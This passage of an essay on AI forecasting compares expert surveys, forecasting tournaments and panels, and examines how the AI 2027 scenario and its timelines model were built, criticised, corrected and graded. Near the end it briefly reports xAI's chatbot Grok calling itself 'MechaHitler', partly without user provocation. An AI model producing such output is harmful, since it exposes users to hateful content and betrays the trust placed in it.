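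The analysts may not have been experts on these questions either. Another commenter, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting in government, noted that analysts specialise, while the tournament covered the whole world, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble for fun.

Few other studies compare experts with trained generalists. In the best one that technicalities and colleagues found in a review that took about two working weeks, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which is unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. The reviewers were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public, but only 40% confident that expertise helps enough in machine learning to favour competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting over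 generalists. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment complained that most of the research they cited didn't include superforecasters, and said that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts.

So an official shouldn't treat the 30% as a reason to prefer the superforecasters' forecast of 8% to the experts' 20% in METR's pilot on a sudden acceleration of AI.

### What AI researchers expect

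AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. So many people have heard its forecast dates, but presumably few of them checked how AI Impacts arrived at them.

AI Impacts published its newest survey results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, though the respondents had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the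 leading AI companies, who have the best view of unreleased systems, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

The headline question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in the following years:

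| Survey year | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The largest revision came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. If researchers had been using all their evidence, they should have revised their forecasts to later dates about as often as to earlier ones. All three revisions were to earlier dates, which would happen one time in eight by chance. Different people answered each time, so this is only weak evidence that 2042 will also prove too late.

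The wording of the question affects the forecast more than the year of the survey does. When AI Impacts asked its 2024 respondents when machines could do every *occupation*, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every *task*. The previous edition had a similar gap. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may imagine a few jobs staying human anyway, such as the priesthood, or may not be thinking carefully. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what is feasible, so a lack of careful thought seems more likely.

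How respondents give their answer has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asks some of them for the year by which the probability of arrival will reach a given level, and others for the probability of arrival by a given year. Both answers should describe the same belief, but people who answer in probabilities tend to put arrival later, perhaps because 10% feels like a safe answer for any date that sounds close.

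The 2016 answers on full automation also suggest that respondents weren't calculating much. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 10% chance of it within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200 years. A careful estimate would be unlikely to produce three such round numbers, each double the last.

In earlier editions of its survey, AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the headline date. So 2047 wasn't necessarily a typical researcher's answer. Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that leaving the answers about occupations out of the headline date made it biased. A later AI Impacts reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers to both questions. It gives a 20%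 chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and recommends against quoting a single median year. An official told "experts say 2042" would plan differently from one told "probably between 2048 and 2103", though both statements come from the same series of surveys.

Nobody can score these dates yet, but AI Impacts also asks about smaller milestones, some of which AI has already passed. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and a year later they expected it in 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could arguably do this in 2023 and definitely by 2024, so even the revised date was too late.

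A median date should be too late about half the time, so one late date doesn't prove bad forecasting. The number of milestones that arrive early is better evidence, but milestones that depend on the same technology tend to arrive early together. More milestones will come due soon. The combined forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 edition, gives at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI will be able to build a payment-processing site from scratch, write a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a large language model without help.

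### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The surveys of researchers didn't include forecasters. The best direct comparison of the two groups so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One aim was to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and they mostly couldn't. After months of argument, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%.

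By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
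| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. If we treat each percentage as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. That comparison isn't quite fair to either group, because nobody should give 50% to any single range on a question with many possible scores. But the gold medal question was yes-or-no, and the superforecasters put the odds at more than 40 to 1 against.

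Thomas Larsen had these kinds of misses in mind when he argued that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly move us, and his critic asked how much trust they should cost. A likelihood ratio gives a rough answer. If the four results were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together:

$$\frac{0.214 \times 0.25 \times 0.435 \times 0.086}{0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023} \approx 65.$$

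The evidence favours the experts on AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025, by something closer to 3 to 1 than 65 to 1. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI would reach 65 to 1 by treating the four results as independent. They weren't independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise raised all four scores. If it counts as a single observation, the ratio is closer to the typical value for one question, about 2.8.

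The experts' advantage on AI may also have come from optimism about technology in general rather than greater knowledge. They expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI, where progress was fast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

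Experts and trained forecasters tied over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the middle of a class to the bottom 3%.

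Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favors such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was enough to give weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. An official should therefore extrapolate the current trend first, then ask twenty decent forecasters rather than one brilliant superforecaster.

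### A one-year test by people who expected fast progress

The participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and looked up to three years ahead. The forecasters in a later survey had seen more of the current technology and looked only one year ahead. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran this survey around the start of 2025, inviting people mostly through X and its newsletter to forecast AI developments for that year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

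The 421 respondents were self-selected. Of the 73% who claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, most had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, whose timelines many people in this field defer to, came third.

Just before or during the survey OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, and this changed some of the starting scores:

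| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score with o3, if it changed | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research tasks in machine learning) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests for professionals) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
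| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and the level human experts reached scores 1, so the forecast that AI would slightly exceed the experts was right. On Cybench, the respondents' forecast was 20 points too low. Some had reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty and hadn't looked at the trend in scores, and others had expected companies to avoid advertising how well their models could hack.

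These are good forecasts by the standard of the 2022 tournament. A no-change rule, which had beaten individuals there, would have missed by 47 points on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld. It would have come close to the respondents' accuracy only on SWE-bench Verified, counting from o3's score. Assuming no change is therefore a much weaker baseline for AI benchmarks than it was for hydrogen prices.

The respondents did less well on the effects of AI outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives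 only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, and extrapolating the earlier trend failed because growth sped up.

They also expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Three questions about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were got a clear answer. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26 on these questions, no better than answering 50% every time. The biggest miss was on chemical and biological weapons, where respondents doubted that models could give much help to people with little training.

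Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so the benchmark results don't necessarily support the respondents' short timelines. The people with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Two people can agree about how AI will score on benchmarks and disagree about what the scores mean, as do Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take several decades. Someone like Erdil can forecast that AI will do very well on RE-Bench next year and still think it will struggle with real research, because RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. So an official shouldn't defer to someone about 2035 just because that person correctly predicted the benchmark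 scores for 2025.

The survey also had no separate group of experts or superforecasters, so although a self-selected crowd of enthusiasts did well on some questions, we can't tell whether a panel of professors would have done worse. The organisers have repeated the exercise for 2026, and say in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that they found it useful to record their forecasts and compare them with events.

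### A standing panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to follow all these groups over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, its first full report, sets out to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, and the institute weights its public sample of about 1,400 people to resemble the US population. Members answer new questions every month, so the institute can see whether they change their minds and, as questions resolve, who was right.

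One early forecast suggests that panellists may be repeating the error of 2022. In the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest METR time horizon at 80% success that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The best system at the start had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, which was above the public's forecast and close to the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

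Superforecasters expected slow AI progress in 2022, but they are no longer more sceptical than experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was also slightly earlier than the experts', 2047 against 2050.

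Even 2028 is later than simple extrapolation suggests. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, as the 50% horizon did from 2019 to 2025, it would reach 8 hours early in 2027. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament were less accurate than trend extrapolation, so the panellists would need better reasons than usual to expect a slowdown, though they may have them.

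Panel members have also raised their expectations of how much AI will matter. The institute uses a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average level that superforecasters expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, that of experts from 7.86 to 8.06, and that of the public from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters raised their average about twice as much as experts did, which could mean that they respond faster to evidence, or only that they started too low and had more to correct.

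Forecasts within each group vary widely around these averages. Sarma and colleagues cite the panel's question on whether, by 2040, AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave it a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. If an official defers to one expert from this panel, the choice of expert will matter more than the choice between experts and superforecasters.

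Some of the panel's questions are also hard to interpret, because nobody can settle by observation whether, say, AI progress has been "rapid". The institute therefore asks members to predict what the panel itself will say in 2030. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match. The first report wrongly presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected that share of their colleagues to call it rapid. A reader known as titotal helped identify the error, and the institute corrected the report, according to an update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

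The AGI question has a similar design. It asks whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so forecasters have to predict both the technology and experts' opinions about it.

### From one-year questions to ten-year questions

Based on the records so far, an official forecasting next year's benchmark results can start from the trend, take the median forecast of a mixed group that follows AI closely, and allow for the result being higher than that median. The official doesn't need to know whether experts or superforecasters predict better, and no study has shown that either group does.

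There is little evidence on how far this skill carries over to longer-term questions. In the persuasion tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on various long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't cluster around any particular view of the risk by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is so far little help in deciding whose long-term assessments to believe.

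That result is weaker than it sounds. Nearly all the participants were fairly good forecasters, and 38 questions are too few to measure small differences in skill well. Even if skill did matter for long-run questions, a study like this could easily miss it, just as height barely predicts scoring in a professional basketball league where everyone is tall. Nobody has shown that short-term skill is useless for predicting the 2040s, but we can't yet use it to decide whose forecasts of that period are better.

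Groups of superforecasters also disagree about AGI. Thirty-three superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave the same chance by about 2029, using the same definition. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members know more about AI, but their interest in it may select for people who think it is a big deal. Some of the difference comes from the year between the forecasts, when ChatGPT came out. But forecasters with track records on elections and wars can evidently still disagree by nearly twenty years about AGI.

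The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One that comes close to what people want to know is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if Bostrom does affirm it, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence. An official who waits for this result before deciding whom to trust will therefore learn much from it only if AGI has already arrived.

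## How was AI 2027 made, and how has it held up?

*AI 2027* puts dates on developments from mid-2025 onwards, so people can compare its first year with what happened without waiting for AGI. It also cites a predecessor as a reason to take it seriously.

### The 2021 forerunner

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post about what he expected from AI over the next five years. He later became the lead author of AI 2027. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of AI 2027, recalls in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that the AI systems of 2021 couldn't hold a conversation, and that with a lot of coaxing, one could add single-digit numbers and be right more than half the time.

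Kokotajlo predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, and that companies would get better answers by spending more computing power on each one. He also predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. All of this happened, though not always when he expected. He thought the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which hadn't appeared by the time Alexander listed these misses in April 2025. Both of the wrong dates were too late, while AI 2027's errors have mostly been predicting things too early.

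A year after the post, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team. He left in 2024 and founded the group that wrote AI 2027, the sequel he had promised in 2021.

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence of expertise that a novice can get. Kokotajlo's is impressive but short. It consists mainly of one post, and its author and one of his collaborators listed the hits and misses given here. Many other people wrote about the future of AI around 2021, and if one of them had turned out to be right instead, readers would now be hearing about that person. The post also stops before AI overtakes people, so it is weak evidence that Kokotajlo can predict what happens after that.

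### Writing the story

Eli Lifland described how the team worked in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined them around the middle of that year. The three worked on every part of the story, with Kokotajlo supplying the overall vision. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

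The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with events up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out the decisions of governments, companies and AI systems.

AI 2027 includes some individually unlikely events, because a scenario built only from the most likely event at each step can leave out events that are more likely than not to happen eventually. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who chose the most likely outcome each month would never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more unlikely events.

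For the more hopeful ending, the authors tried for a while to write a story in which humanity has plenty of time to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a believable political route to it. In the ending they published, the leading company slows down for only a few months and its safety work happens to succeed. Lifland says they would all agree that the people in that story couldn't have been very confident of success.

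Five research supplements accompany the story and influenced it to different degrees. Dean finished much of the computing power forecast early, and the team copied its numbers into the story. For the supplement on AI goals, the team listed several hypotheses about what goals advanced AI systems would have and used the most likely one in the story. The security supplement mostly confirmed that China could plausibly steal the leading model. The takeoff forecast covers the period from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It helped the team decide how far apart to place the milestones in between.

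The timelines forecast, which predicts when automated coding will arrive, had the least influence on the story. The team set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they began, long before the published model existed. Moving everything by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, but the team says they would have done it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

Many readers saw a dramatic story with simulations behind it and mistakenly took the story to be what the simulations predicted. One author estimated the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the story, and thought almost none of the story's reviewers had looked at it. So a reader who trusted the date because more than 100 people had given feedback was deferring to people who mostly hadn't checked the model.

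### The original timelines model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They define this as AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own estimates. The forecast used two methods.

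The first extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In early 2025, the best public model could do tasks that take a person 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate. The authors had to decide how long a task an AI must handle to count as a superhuman coder, and how quickly the horizon would double until then. They settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months, its figure of 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, and an even faster trend on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

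They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take as long as the last one (exponential growth), 45% that each would take 10% less time (one kind of "superexponential" growth), and 10% that each would take 10% more. If T is the first doubling time and n is the number of doublings needed, the first two cases take

$$nT \qquad\text{and}\qquad T\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{1-0.9}.$$

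Using the authors' median inputs, and 2,000 hours of work per year, gives these waiting times:

| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
| Doublings needed, starting from 15 minutes | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| Wait if doublings always take 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

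The two authors' estimates of how capable the AI has to be differ by a factor of 80. This makes a difference of more than two years if growth is exponential, but only about eight months if it's superexponential. So the choice of curve matters a lot, and the authors made it largely by intuition.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they release. It also assumes that AI speeds up the research along the way. In Lifland's version, a superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model. The other half comes from computing power, which doesn't speed up, so overall progress becomes (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing inputs from the authors' ranges. The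 median arrival date was 2027 for both authors.

The second method starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, on which the median human score after eight hours of work was 0.66. It asks when AI will score 1.5, which the authors think is roughly what the best human could average. Then it adds the time AI would need to get from neat benchmark tasks to real work at an AI company. The authors split this into seven gaps and estimated each in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

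| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

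FutureSearch's total is more than twice Jurkovic's, though both had the same evidence. By this method, FutureSearch's median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Adjusting for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, moved the medians to 2033, 2030 and 2028 respectively.

The inputs that came from data were the 15-minute horizon, the past doubling times, the RE-Bench scores and the past fall in AI prices. Most of the inputs that determine how far AI still has to go were judgements, including the horizon a superhuman coder needs, the shape of the curve and most of the gaps.

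Lifland's estimate for working without ready-made feedback shows what that judgement involved. He guessed that losing quick feedback would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work can be far harder to evaluate than the benchmark, and then by 10–50%, because he expected AI to have closed much of the gap by then. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to calculate the result, roughly 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. Writing the steps down lets readers dispute them, but it doesn't make the guesses more reliable.

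*Comments on AI 2027* argues that adding up gaps has a poor history in AI. People are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so when AI closes the gaps they listed, they find more. An AI 2027 author replied that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer in advance that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding, but accepted that the history should worry them. The row for unforeseen gaps is meant to cover this, but Lifland's estimate of 5.5 months for it seems small.

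### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who read both the write-up and the code.

The first target was the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

$$T\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{T}{0.1}=10\,T.$$

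If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035. However, the result is very sensitive to the 10%. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%. AI 2027 treated the 10% as certain and gave no particular reason for it.

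titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up in algorithmic progress from AI tools was 3–30%.

On the second method, titotal pointed out that the write-up shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never uses it. The simulation instead uses each forecaster's dates for when AI will reach a score of 1.5. The fit also assumes that scores will level off at around 2.0. If they levelled off at 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5.

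The graph that most people saw, on the scenario's website, showed a steep curve of rising time horizons, and Alexander shared it as AI 2027's prediction. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model hadn't produced the curve and that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, while the model used 10%. It also gave the latest AI system a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Comparing new results with this curve therefore doesn't test AI 2027's forecast.

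titotal drew six curves, each of which arguably fits the past data if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of it. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive anywhere from within a year to never. titotal endorsed none of the curves and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

### The authors' reply

The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team's full answer, came out in late 2025. The team agreed that the model had "a few outright errors" but denied that it was bad, and they liked the six curves.

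The strange result for 2022 came mostly from a bug. The model needed to raise the speed of algorithmic research gradually from 1.1 times the normal rate to 8.5 times. Lifland had intended to grow only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code grew the whole number. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two versions give

$$1+0.1\times\left(\tfrac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{1/2}\approx 1.87 \ \text{ (intended)}, \qquad 1.1\times\left(\tfrac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{1/2}\approx 3.06 \ \text{ (in the code)}.$$

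When run backwards in time, the faulty version eventually gives a value below 1, which would mean that AI tools once slowed research down. Fixing the bug moved the median date about nine months later. The corrections, combined with changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few by the authors themselves, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

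The AI 2027 team considers this normal for a young field, and mentions that fixing some badly wrong inputs in Tom Davidson's takeoff model moved its median about ten years earlier. The comparison is fair, but a reader who had adopted August 2027 from the model was relying on a date that could move by more than two years when someone checked the model, without any news about AI.

The nanosecond objection has a good answer. AI 2027 assumes that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. The Reddit user's test lowered the horizon without lengthening the doubling. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the one before and the doubling time at 15 minutes is 4.5 months, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years. AI would then take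 roughly 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

They also defended superexponential growth itself, and said they should have given it more than 45% weight. An AI better than people at every coding task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. They added that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 100-year task may need to learn little more to do a 500-year one.

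These arguments support faster growth eventually, but they don't establish whether it starts at horizons of hours or of years, and that determines whether the forecast is 2027 or the 2030s. Lifland's intuition is that faster growth becomes substantial between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he found the model's curve too aggressive at short horizons. So titotal was right that the authors hadn't justified this curve, even if they are right about where it ends up.

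### The new model and the authors' changing dates

On 31 December 2025 the team replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which covers both timelines and takeoff. It ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so the horizon grows more slowly if investment in chips or the hiring of researchers slows. Lifland told AXRP that he now puts a 90% probability on superexponential growth, with a wide range for how strong it is. His median estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last.

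The new model also has a slightly different target, the "automated coder". An AI counts as one when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the team improved the model again, using evidence on AI R&D uplift and company revenue as well as time horizons. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their timelines shortened slightly and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

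The authors' dates have also changed. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began. By publication, his median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still the single year he thought most likely. Lifland's median for AGI was then about 2031, down from the mid-2030s a year earlier. On launch day, Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that the other authors' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast.

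In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years after that. Someone who wants to defer to "the AI 2027 team" has to choose which member's forecast to use, and from which date.

### Grading the first year

That same month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's first months with what happened. It estimated a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means reality is moving as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65.

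| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The result for SWE-bench Verified is worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when AI 2027 appeared. AI made only 2.5 of the 13 points of progress that AI 2027 predicted, and even at the end of the year the best score was below 85%. The forecasters in the AI Digest's survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark. AI 2027 was much more accurate about revenue than the survey's respondents, whose forecasts were far too low.

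METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the April 2025 model, counting only simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the public graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe that curve as an error and say their newer model would have given something in between. The first comparison is a fair test of the model, but the second is more relevant to readers who followed the graph in 2025, since they had no way of knowing they should use a different curve.

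Uplift was well behind. When they wrote the story, the authors overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. METR later ran a randomised trial with open-source programmers and found that early-2025 AI tools slowed them down. The authors now think that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. One of the graders explained on the AI blog Second Thoughts that the category's low score of 17% comes mostly from this correction. Uplift grew during 2025, but from a lower level than the story assumed.

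Investment in computing power was mostly on pace. The possible exception is the largest single training run. The authors doubt that any company had used substantially more computing power in a single run than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they are extremely unsure because companies disclose so little.

Most of the story's descriptions also held up. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them, while coding agents became popular among programmers. Some of these predictions were easy. The authors note, for example, that the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

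Other predictions are hard to grade. AI 2027 predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as the Bing chatbot's bizarre behaviour in 2023, except ones that users provoked. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this but not all of it, and Lifland and Kokotajlo left it as a potential counterexample. AI 2027 also predicted that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader objected because he took this to mean every day or week, but Lifland and Kokotajlo counted more frequent releases as a success.

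### What 65% depends on

The total depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58–66% depending on whether they used means or medians. Taking all 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

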